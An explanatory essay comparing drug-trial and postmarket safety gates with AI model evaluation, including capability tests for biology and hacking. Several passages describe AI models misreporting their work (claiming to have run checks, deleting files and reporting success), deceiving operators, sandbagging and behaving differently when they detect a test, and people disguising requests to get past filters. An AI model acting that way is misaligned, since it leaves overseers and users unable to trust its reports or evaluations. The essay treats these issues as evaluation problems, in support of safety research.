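# Which development gates catch dangerous AI capabilities and which miss them: a comparison with drug development

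## The gates a drug passes and the gates an AI model passes

Drug developers test a new medicine in stages, first outside the human body and then in growing numbers of people, before a regulator decides whether a company may sell it. Developers of large AI models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now put each new model through stages too. Both processes consist of gates, which are points where a drug or model may not go further until someone has reviewed specified evidence. Both processes continue after sale or release, because some problems appear only once very many people use the product.

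Drug regulators have decades of records on which problems trials find and which they miss, while AI developers have only a few years' worth. Nobody yet knows how far testing a model before release can replace monitoring it afterwards.

The two sequences are roughly parallel, but passing a drug gate does not prove the same thing as passing the AI gate in the same row. The numbers of people come from *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines.

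| Drug stage | People involved | AI stage at about the same point |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and laboratory studies | None | Forecasts before training, then checks during training |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Decision to allow internal use |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Tests before release |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Staged release to chosen users |
| Approval and sale | Everyone with a prescription | General release |
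| Phase 4 and surveillance | Several thousand in trials, plus all other patients | Monitoring after release |

### How a drug reaches patients

Before a company gives a new compound to people, it must send the FDA its animal data, including toxicity results, along with manufacturing details and a trial plan. The FDA then has 30 days to let the trial begin or impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops it. Animal studies are a crude guide to how a drug will affect people. The FDA says more than 90 percent of the drugs that clear them never win approval, and it is now phasing out animal tests where an equivalent or better method exists.

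In Phase 1, researchers spend several months finding the dose a body can tolerate and the side effects of higher doses. The volunteers are usually healthy, but cancer trials use patients. Phase 2 can last two years and enrolls a few hundred people who have the disease. That is too few to establish a benefit, so researchers mainly gather more safety data and use it to design Phase 3. In Phase 3, which lasts one to four years, the company has to demonstrate that the drug helps a particular group of patients, and it collects most of its safety data.

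The FDA then weighs the drug's benefit against its known risks and the open questions about its safety. Associated Press' *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026) recounts that for decades the agency expected two successful trials, the second to confirm that the first was not a fluke. Exceptions became more common from the 1990s, and over the last five years the agency approved roughly 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single study. In February 2026, its leaders announced that one study would become the default. The draft guidance that followed in June is worded more cautiously. It describes circumstances in which a company "may be able to rely on" one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

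Regulators do not expect trials to find everything. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared with the United States and Japan, covers drugs taken for long periods for conditions that do not threaten life. It anticipates that about 1,500 people will be treated before approval, of whom 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. Under the guideline, companies are not expected to characterise side effects that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the FDA accepts that even after rigorous testing, some risks will come to light only when tens of thousands or millions of people take the drug.

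So monitoring continues after approval. The FDA's *Step 5* describes two systems for finding problems. Manufacturers, health professionals and patients can report them through MedWatch, while Sentinel takes a more active approach, searching health records and insurance claims for signs of harm. Companies also run Phase 4 trials in patients who have the condition the drug treats. When a problem emerges, the FDA can add cautions to the instructions for use or take stronger measures.

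### How an AI model reaches users

Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Before it begins, developers extrapolate from smaller models to estimate the new model's capabilities, so that they can prepare security and other precautions in time. Overall performance tends to rise smoothly with computing power, but particular skills, such as writing code that breaks into a network, are much harder to forecast. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for safety margins in the thresholds at which a company must strengthen its precautions.

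During training, developers save copies of the model at intervals and test them. They can also read samples of what the model writes while it practises tasks, to look for cheating or deception. These findings are provisional, since later training may add or remove both abilities and bad habits.

Internal use means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model before, or without, public release. It deserves its own gate because the model may have access to the company's source code and computers, and can do damage there without the public knowing the model exists. Internal use falls at a similar point in the sequence to Phase 1. But Phase 1 volunteers are few and closely watched, and a regulator has seen the plan, whereas an AI company can usually give its whole workforce access to a model without outside approval.

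Before release, the company and sometimes outside testers measure what the model can do in dangerous fields, try to get past its protections and observe how it acts in simulated work. Developers often publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model, although *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven. In some cases the company releases the model in stages, first to a few chosen users and then more widely. After release, the company monitors real use for misbehaviour, misuse or harm. Automated filters scan conversations, staff investigate suspicious accounts and users complain, and the developer can respond by closing an account or going back to an older version.

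That last gate largely disappears for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer can neither withdraw the model nor monitor its use.

Companies order and combine these steps differently. Some may begin internal use long before the main tests are finished, skip staged release, or give updates fewer checks than new models. Most of the gates are also voluntary. Stelling and colleagues found that the safety policies published by twelve companies often state only that the company "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development. California now requires large developers to publish a safety policy that also covers internal use, and can fine a company that violates its own policy. The European Union's AI Act also creates obligations for developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. Neither law requires a developer to wait for a licence, as a drug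 company must.

There is also no settled equivalent of the 1,500 patients, such as a required number of test conversations or hours of attempted hacking before a model's release. Ziosi and colleagues see a lack of stable scientific consensus across the field. An AI product is also less fixed than a pill. Better software around a model can give it new tools and let it finish tasks it previously failed, so a test result from the day of release can go out of date even if the model's parameters don't change.

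### Capability, misbehaviour, safeguards and misuse

People call AI models "dangerous" in several senses, and the evidence differs for each. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into defended networks, even if the model never does it. The evidence for one is a score on a capability test, which measures the most a model can do in a dangerous field, usually with its safeguards switched off.

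Misbehaviour is an action a model takes against the wishes of its developer or user, such as deceiving them or exceeding its permissions. It shows up in transcripts and action logs. A model can misbehave without having any dangerous capability, for instance by deleting a customer's files and reporting that all went well. A model may also have a dangerous capability, such as the ability to cripple a hospital network, and go for years without misbehaving.

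Safeguards are measures such as filters, refusals and account checks that limit what a released model will do. Testers find weaknesses in safeguards by getting past them, but this reveals little about how the model acts when nobody is attacking it. Evidence of human misuse appears in account records and in the harm to victims. If a criminal gets working attack code by disguising the request as homework, the model's capability and the filter's failure let that person do harm, but the model has not deceived anyone or exceeded its permissions.

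Developers' own arguments for safety divide along similar lines. Stelling and colleagues list three usual ones: the model lacks the dangerous ability, protective measures would prevent harm even if it had it, or the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. A high score on a hacking test refutes the first argument but not the other two. A transcript of the model lying to its operator seriously weakens the third but has no bearing on the first. A gate can therefore work well for one kind of problem and be nearly useless for another.

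Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out all a model can do, using prompts, tools, computing time or further training. A poor result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did too little. Drug researchers do something similar when they test doses above the one they intend to sell, and the FDA regards the resulting data as highly informative about safety. But testers of AI models have no scale for effort like milligrams for a dose, and they cannot be sure how far below the maximum they stopped. Outsiders with more time may later get more out of the same model.

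Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. A scenario can look artificial if, for example, a company has an implausible name or a password is too easy to find. A model that detects such cues may act more carefully than it would with a real customer. It may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, so a capability test underestimates it. Drug trials have no real equivalent, because a pill's chemistry is the same in a trial as at home, although patients may behave differently.

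### The rule of three

Suppose a trial ends without a single case of some feared side effect. How common could the side effect still be? Let every patient have the same chance *p* of suffering it, independently of the others. One patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* patients escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

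(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and advised using it for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the exact bound is 9.5 percent and the rule gives 10 percent. The European guideline is based on the same arithmetic. If 100 patients are treated for a year with no serious event, there is reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no higher than 3 percent.

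For 3,000 patients, the top of the usual range for Phase 3, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. That is a weak guarantee for a popular drug, because a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has about a 74 percent chance of not appearing among 3,000 people but would still harm about 100 of the first million users.

The same calculation applies to misbehaviour. After 3,000 test conversations without a deception, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million conversations a day would produce 10,000 deceptions daily. AI developers have a large advantage here, because running a million more tests takes computing time rather than years of trials with volunteers. They can usually run enough tests, but meeting the rule's assumptions is harder.

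One assumption is that the tested cases represent the later ones. Trials admit patients by strict criteria, but after approval doctors may treat anyone the prescribing information allows. NCATS's *Assist With Monitoring Safety*, a guide from a US government research centre, notes this difference for Phase 4. Test prompts that developers invent may differ just as much from real requests, and evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can make results unrepresentative even when the prompts are realistic. Ten thousand variations on one scenario are also not ten thousand independent trials. Misuse breaks the assumption altogether, because an attacker searches for a request that works rather than drawing requests at random.

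The rule also assumes that observers recognise the event when it occurs. A heart attack in an elderly patient looks like one that would have happened anyway, and researchers may see that the drug contributed only by comparing patients who took it with patients who took a placebo. An AI model that falsely reports that it checked its work looks successful to anyone who reads the report but not the log. In both cases the count of zero is wrong, and a larger *n* makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

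### "First visible" and "caught"

A missed problem is first visible at the earliest stage whose records contain evidence of it. It is caught at the later stage where someone able to act on it recognises it and does so.

In a hypothetical Phase 2 trial, three patients have abnormal liver tests. The company attributes the results to alcohol, and the drug goes on sale. Two years later, after reports of liver failure, the FDA has it withdrawn. The problem was first visible in Phase 2 but was caught only after approval. Similarly, an AI model might occasionally claim in its training transcripts to have run a test when it hasn't. If nobody reads the transcripts, the developer might correct the fault only when customers complain. A tester who notices a problem but whose warning changes nothing has not caught it.

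The remedy depends on the gap between the two dates. If the evidence was in the records early, the developer needed to read them more closely or give a reviewer more power to stop the release, and further tests might only have produced more unread results. If the earlier records contained no evidence, closer reading would not have helped, and the developer can either invent a new test or rely on monitoring.

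People decide in hindsight when a danger was "first visible", once they know what to look for. At the time, three odd liver results may have been lost among hundreds of harmless ones. The date also depends on which records survive and which of them a company publishes. AI training records mostly stay private, so the earliest date an outsider can establish for a model may be later than the true one.

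## Where drugs fail, and what appears only after approval

The drug industry has kept records long enough to show at which gate candidates drop out and, less reliably, why. In *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, Chancellor (2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023 for Citeline, a company that sells data on drug research. A programme is one drug aimed at one disease, so a drug tried against five cancers counts five times. The table applies Chancellor's pass rates to 1,000 programmes entering Phase 1.

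| Gate | Share that passes | Programmes entering | Programmes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 1,000 | 527 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 473 | 341 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 132 | 59 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 73 | 6 |
| Approved | | 67 | |

Multiplying the rates gives 0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918, or about 0.067, so roughly one programme in fifteen ends in approval. Phase 2 is the hardest gate, since it stops 72 percent of the programmes that reach it. Phase 1 stops more programmes in total because every programme enters it. The regulator's review stops only 6 of the original 1,000, by which point companies have dropped most of their weak candidates.

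These rates have been falling. A 2014 article put the chance of approval from Phase 1 at 10.4 percent, and a 2021 update put it at 7.9 percent. The Phase 1 pass rate fell the most, from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to under 40 percent in 2021–23. Chancellor argues that Phase 1 used to be a safety check on healthy volunteers, but companies now often enroll patients and look for early signs of benefit, so they abandon drugs they would once have taken into Phase 2. If that is right, some of the fall reflects a better gate rather than worse drugs. The decline may have paused. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before.

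Over a longer period, failure rates have changed surprisingly little. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gathered rates from 25 publications and found an average of about 90 percent in the 1960s, 80 percent in the 1980s and 91 percent in the 2010s. The early figures are uncertain because studies from those decades often covered fewer than 100 drugs.

### Most late failures are drugs that do not work

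The reasons companies give for stopping drug programmes suggest that a 93 percent failure rate overstates how many dangerous drugs the gates keep away from patients. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) counted 218 programmes that failed between Phase 2 and submission to a regulator in 2013–2015, of which 174 had a stated reason. According to *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* (Ovics, Regev and colleagues, 2020), the drug did not work well enough in 52 percent of cases and was not safe enough in 24 percent, which includes drugs whose effective dose was too close to a harmful one. Companies attributed the rest to strategy (15 percent), commercial prospects (6 percent) or operational trouble (3 percent).

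Safety also accounted for a smaller share of failures at the later gate, falling from 25 percent in Phase 2 to 14 percent in Phase 3. Lack of efficacy accounted for 55 percent of Phase 3 failures. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) describes an analysis of 142 AstraZeneca projects that fits this pattern. Projects that failed in animal studies or Phase 1 did so mainly for safety reasons, while those that failed in Phases 2 and 3 mostly lacked efficacy.

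A drug that fails for lack of efficacy contains no hidden danger, though it would harm patients who took it instead of a treatment that works. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model too weak to be worth selling, which no safety gate is needed to stop. Anyone who cites the low approval rate for drugs as proof of what strict testing catches should first exclude these efficacy failures, which make up at least half of the late failures.

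None of the newer figures replaces Harrison's split. Filipova and colleagues averaged 36 datasets and attributed 77 percent of failures to "biological" reasons, a category that combines efficacy, safety and how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. Their data end in 2016. Several members of the team work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and a critic objected that the figure does not show that animal tests caused the failures. The team's reply, *Six decades of evidence*, accepts that the 77 percent summarises reported reasons and that the team did not try to measure how much animal testing contributed.

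Epistemic AI (2026), a software company, announced an analysis of terminated Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials in which strategic business decisions were the most common reason for termination. A company may close one trial of a drug and continue others, so a terminated trial does not always mean a failed drug. All of these counts also rely on reasons supplied by the companies, and a firm with nervous investors may prefer "strategic" to "unsafe". In Harrison's sample, 44 of the 218 programmes had no stated reason.

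### Risks that emerge after approval

Researchers measure what the gates miss by counting postmarket safety events, which are withdrawals, boxed warnings and official safety notices that come after approval. A boxed warning is a caution about life-threatening or other serious effects, printed inside a black border in the prescribing information. According to *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings*, reasonable evidence of a link to a serious hazard is enough to require a warning, without proof that the drug caused the harm.

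*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32 percent) had at least one postmarket safety event. There were 123 events in total: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety notices and 3 withdrawals. The affected drugs had their first event a median of 4.2 years after approval.

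An older study, *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002), used a narrower definition and found a lower figure. It covered the 548 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, using 26 annual volumes of a standard American drug reference, and left out safety notices and biological products such as antibodies. By 2000, 56 of the drugs (10.2 percent) had a new boxed warning or had left the market for safety reasons, but the study estimated a drug's chance of such an event over 25 years at 20 percent.

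The two numbers differ because a drug approved in 1998 had only two years in which to run into trouble before the study ended. A simple count treats it as safe. Lasser and colleagues instead used the Kaplan–Meier method, which takes each year after approval in turn and asks what share of the drugs still under observation got through it without an event. Multiplying those shares gives the chance of lasting *t* years:

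S(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₜ/*n*ₜ)

Here *n* is the number of drugs under observation at the start of a given year on the market and *d* is the number that had an event during it. After 25 years S was about 0.8, which means an estimated 20 percent of drugs had an event by then. That estimate is less certain than the early part of the curve because the last few factors depend on the small group of drugs approved in the mid-1970s. Half of the warnings and withdrawals came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals within two. The FDA objected at the time that the analysis overstated the problem, according to *Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002).

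The most recent study suggests a modest improvement, or possibly none, since 2007, when Congress gave the FDA more power to demand studies and monitoring after approval. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) compared drugs approved before and after the law took effect. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019, 130 (23.2 percent) had a safety event by the end of 2024. The share with an event in the first five years fell from 20.7 percent to 14.4 percent, a difference that chance could explain. Among drugs with an event within five years, the median time to the event fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, which chance is unlikely to explain. The FDA may now be finding about as many problems as before but finding the early ones sooner.

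If Harrison's percentages hold for the 1,000 programmes in the table, Phase 2 stops about 85 for safety and Phase 3 about 8. Of the 67 that win approval, Doernberg's figure implies that 15 or 16 will later have a safety event. These rough estimates combine different datasets and omit the dangerous drugs that Phase 1 stops, so they give little more than an order of magnitude. Most drugs with later safety events stay on sale because doctors judge them worth the risk for some patients.

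Speed of approval seems to matter, although the evidence is mixed. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many events among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence for serious diseases, and 1.9 times as many among those it approved close to its deadline. But drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs approved before and after a 1992 law meant to speed up reviews. The rate of new boxed warnings and withdrawals rose from 21.2 per 100 drugs before the law to 26.7 after it, but the study could not establish that faster review was the cause.

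Some drugs are withdrawn because of dangers that had appeared before approval. Lasser and colleagues describe two examples. Before the FDA approved alosetron, a bowel drug, researchers had linked it to a serious inflammation of the colon. Reports on the antibiotic grepafloxacin before its approval included disturbances of the heart's electrical rhythm and two possible deaths. Both drugs later left the market because of those same effects.

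### TGN1412, fialuridine and rofecoxib

Three well-known cases show different ways that development gates can miss a drug's harms. In March 2006, doctors at a commercial research unit in a London hospital gave an antibody called TGN1412 to people for the first time. The German company TeGenero had designed it to treat leukaemia and autoimmune disease by stimulating T cells, which are part of the immune system. Six healthy men received the drug a few minutes apart, and two more received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, all six were having a severe immune reaction, and their organs began to fail. They survived after intensive care, though one lost parts of his fingers and toes.

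The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. The antibody binds to a receptor on the T cells that reacted in the men, but researchers later found that the equivalent monkey cells lack this receptor, so testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger. Phase 1 did catch the problem, at once and before any patient took the drug, but the dosing schedule meant that six men were harmed when it could have been one. European regulators afterwards advised companies to leave a gap between dosing the first volunteers, and to consider starting from the lowest dose likely to have any effect. Animal tests miss more ordinary dangers too. Ovics and colleagues put the sensitivity of animal tests for one dangerous heart-rhythm effect at 64 to 82 percent, so the tests miss 18 to 36 percent of the drugs that cause it.

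The antiviral fialuridine caused harm slowly. In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health began giving it to 15 people with chronic hepatitis B for a planned 24 weeks. Previous trials had lasted four weeks at most. In the thirteenth week one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but the damage continued. Seven patients developed severe liver injury. Five of them died, and two survived with transplants. Fialuridine had been poisoning their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, and the effect built up for weeks before any symptoms appeared.

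The injury was harder to recognise because the patients had hepatitis B, which also damages the liver. An FDA task force later concluded that the shorter trials had already shown signs of toxicity, which investigators had blamed on existing illness. A 1995 Institute of Medicine panel reviewed the same trials and largely cleared the investigators, so the two bodies in effect disagreed about when the danger was first visible.

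Rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, passed every gate. The FDA approved it in 1999, and tens of millions of people took it. In a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients published in 2000, 0.4 percent of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to rule that out. A trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel answered the question, because it compared the drug with a placebo. It followed 2,586 people for up to three years. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

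The difference of 0.72 amounts to about seven extra events a year among 1,000 patients. Across millions of users, that adds up to many thousands of events a year, but a family doctor with thirty patients on the drug would expect only one extra event every four or five years, among people old enough to have heart attacks without it.

### Why trials miss harms

Drug trials can miss harms because they enroll too few patients or end too soon. Researchers who studied drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 told The Hospitalist that most pivotal trials, the ones the FDA bases its approvals on, enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect as many as 1 person in 333. Adding patients doesn't help detect a harm that takes longer to develop than the trial lasts. If the fialuridine researchers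 had enrolled 1,500 people for four weeks, they would probably have seen little more than they did with a few dozen.

Trials also study a narrower range of people than those who later take the drug. The FDA approved cisapride for night-time heartburn in adults. Paediatricians then prescribed it widely to infants with reflux, and Lasser and colleagues cite reports that 24 of them died. No trial in adults, however large or long, could have measured the risk to infants.

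Trials can also miss dangerous interactions with other medicines. Companies usually limit what else trial volunteers may take, so that they can tell which medicine caused an effect, but patients at home face no such limits. Terfenadine, a popular hay fever drug, could cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances in people who also took certain other medicines, such as the antifungal ketoconazole, which slowed its breakdown in the body. It received a boxed warning almost nine years after approval and left the market after nearly thirteen. Of the 16 withdrawals that Lasser and colleagues list, 4 were for drug interactions. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of medicines on sale, so companies can test only the combinations they have some chemical reason to worry about.

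Trials can also miss a drug's harm by measuring a substitute outcome. It may take years to learn whether a drug prolongs life, so a trial may measure something quicker that should go along with it, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death, and the FDA approved both drugs on that basis in the mid-1980s. The approval trials had measured this effect correctly, but a later trial that counted deaths found more among patients on the drugs than among those on a placebo.

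Companies are supposed to fill such gaps with trials after approval. But *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* (Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues, 2019) notes that when a drug is approved on a substitute outcome, the confirming study often comes years late and may also fail to measure how patients fare. The paper examined 37 drugs for which the FDA had not requested any new clinical studies. Companies ran 600 trials of these drugs anyway, but only 72 were confined to the use the FDA had originally approved. Most tested the drugs for new diseases, which could open new markets. The median trial had 44 participants, too few to rule out even a side effect that affects 1 patient in 20.

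### How surveillance works

That leaves a great deal to surveillance, which in the United States begins with individual reports to MedWatch. Manufacturers must pass on what doctors and patients tell them. The reports go into a database that received 335,624 in 2006 and 2,191,808 in 2019, according to Ovics and colleagues. FDA staff can't investigate each one, so they use statistics to find combinations of drug and illness that appear more often than expected.

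One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure, while 5,000 of the million reports about all other drugs do. The ratio is

(40 / 1,000) ÷ (5,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.04 / 0.005 = 8

Liver failure's share of reports is eight times as large for the new drug as for other drugs. Reviewers would then read the 40 cases, checking when the symptoms began, whether they stopped when the patient came off the drug, and what else could explain them. The method works best for rare and striking illnesses. It is much weaker for something like the heart attacks rofecoxib caused, because heart attacks appear in the reports on many drugs that older people take.

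The ratio does not show how common the side effect is, because the database doesn't record how many people took the drug. If 40 cases came from 20,000 users, the apparent risk is 1 in 500. If they came from 4 million, it is 1 in 100,000, which may be no higher than among people who never took the drug. The case count is also unreliable. Lasser and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10 percent of all adverse reactions reach the FDA's voluntary reporting system, so the true number of cases might be 400 or more. The share reported also varies, because doctors report more when a drug is new or in the news, and lawsuits bring in reports in bulk. The growth in reports, which Ovics and colleagues call alarming, could come from more prescriptions and easier reporting even if medicines were getting safer.

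The insurance claims and health records in Sentinel solve part of the problem, because they include the patients who came to no harm. Analysts can compare people starting a new drug with similar people starting an older one and calculate the rate of harm in each group. But doctors choose who gets which drug. If they save the new one for their sickest patients, it will look dangerous even when it is harmless. Analysts adjust for the differences they can find in the records, but the records don't include everything that influenced the doctor's choice. Only a randomised trial removes that problem, and it took one to settle the argument over rofecoxib.

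A company that runs its own AI model starts with one advantage. It knows how many conversations the model has handled, though it still has to find the harmful ones.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes at the FDA mostly reduce the evidence it asks for before approval. Its April 2025 plan to phase out animal tests starts with monoclonal antibodies, the class to which TGN1412 belonged. Tests in monkeys had wrongly suggested that TGN1412 was safe, so little may be lost by dropping them, but the first standard laboratory tests on human cells also missed the reaction. Scientists reproduced it only later, after changing how they presented the antibody to the cells.

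In September 2025 the FDA set out a route to approval for drugs that treat very rare genetic diseases, generally those with fewer than 1,000 patients in the United States. A company may win approval with one adequate trial, even without a comparison group, plus strong supporting evidence. The agency has little choice with so few patients, and a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000 might never occur among them.

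The decision in February 2026 to make one pivotal trial the default for ordinary drugs affects far more people. Besides guarding against a fluke, the second trial exposed more patients to the drug. If two trials each give the drug to 500 people and no one suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at 1 in 333, compared with 1 in 167 for a single trial. The effect may be smaller for long-term medicines, because the guideline anticipates about 1,500 treated patients however many pivotal trials are run, and a company could reach that total with other studies.

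By contrast, the FDA explained in draft guidance in January 2025 how it would use a power Congress granted it in 2022 to require that a company seeking accelerated approval have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. The need is clearest for cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved by that route from 2011 to 2020. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding an ordinary warning to the prescribing information, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

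## Capability tests in biology and hacking

Capability tests have so far mattered most in biology and hacking. The concern is that a model could guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon, or break into networks by itself. Testers caught both dangers before general release in 2025 and 2026, although in biology the companies acted because they could not rule out the danger, without having demonstrated it.

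### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sorts its precautions into AI Safety Levels. Before May 2025, it released every model under level 2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its parameters from opportunistic thieves. Level 3 strengthens both protections so that they should withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The company's policy at the time required level 3 for any model that had passed a set capability threshold or that the company had not yet established was far enough below it.

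Anthropic applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 because of the second condition. When it released the model in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether level 3 was necessary and might relax the protections if further tests came out well. It later called this a precautionary decision and attributed it to the model's improving test results.

Anthropic's system card for the model describes one of those tests. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25 percent. Those who also had Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, averaged 42 percent, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, two and a half times the internet-only score. The margins of error were 11 to 13 points either way, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact ratio. Anthropic released Sonnet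 4 under level 2. In a press article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that in internal testing Opus 4 had advised novices more effectively than earlier models.

Under level 3, separate filters check Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. They sometimes block legitimate scientific questions too. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways past the filters. It also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's parameters, so that stealing them would take long enough to be noticed. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing these measures when its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them.

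OpenAI faced a similar choice two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In its July 2025 system card, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this. It still treated the system as High, which it had not done for any earlier product in biology. The extra protections included a fast filter that picked out conversations about biology and a slower one that checked whether the content was dangerous.

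Both AI companies acted on the evidence before release, but they added safeguards rather than holding their products back. A drug regulator with results this ambiguous would probably have asked for another trial. Because the companies went ahead, the benefit of catching the problem depended on how well the safeguards worked.

### Why failing a test proves less than passing one

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but failures are harder to interpret. If a model would succeed in 5 percent of its attempts at some attack, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of seeing only failures. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 failures in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 5 percent. Even that result applies only to the prompts, tools and time limits used in the test. And a 5 percent success rate is not very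 reassuring when an attacker can keep trying.

Companies therefore tend to argue indirectly that a model lacks a dangerous capability, by showing that it fails at something easier. For example, a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. Once the model starts passing the easier test, the testers lose this evidence of safety but gain little evidence of danger, because good exam answers may still be of little use to someone working in a lab. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Opus 4.

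By 2025, the best models were outscoring human experts on biology tests. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, presents 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists, who had internet access and answered only questions in their own specialities, averaged 22 percent, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 percent. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than its PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry.

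### Trials of how much models help novices

Researchers have begun to use randomised trials to study whether a model that answers well can also help a person. They recruit novices, randomly assign them to use AI models or only the internet, give both groups the same work, and compare the results. These studies are the closest thing in AI testing to a clinical trial. They have a control group and a main outcome named in advance, and they measure what people achieve rather than a substitute for it. A benchmark score is a substitute outcome, like the steadier heartbeats that won approval for encainide and flecainide, and it can mislead in the same way.

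OpenAI published an early version of this test, using GPT-4, in January 2024. The company recruited 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students, who gave written answers but did no laboratory work. Graders marked the answers out of 10. Average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts with access to the model and 0.25 points higher among students with access, but chance could explain either difference.

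*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted five tasks that stood in for the stages of a longer piece of work, and the investigators did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was how many people completed the core sequence. Of the 77 with AI models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

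The trial was too small for this result to establish that AI gave no benefit. So few people finished in either group that the researchers had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22 percent, more than three times the internet group's rate. The results on the separate tasks point to some benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the most notable gap was 69 percent against 55. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

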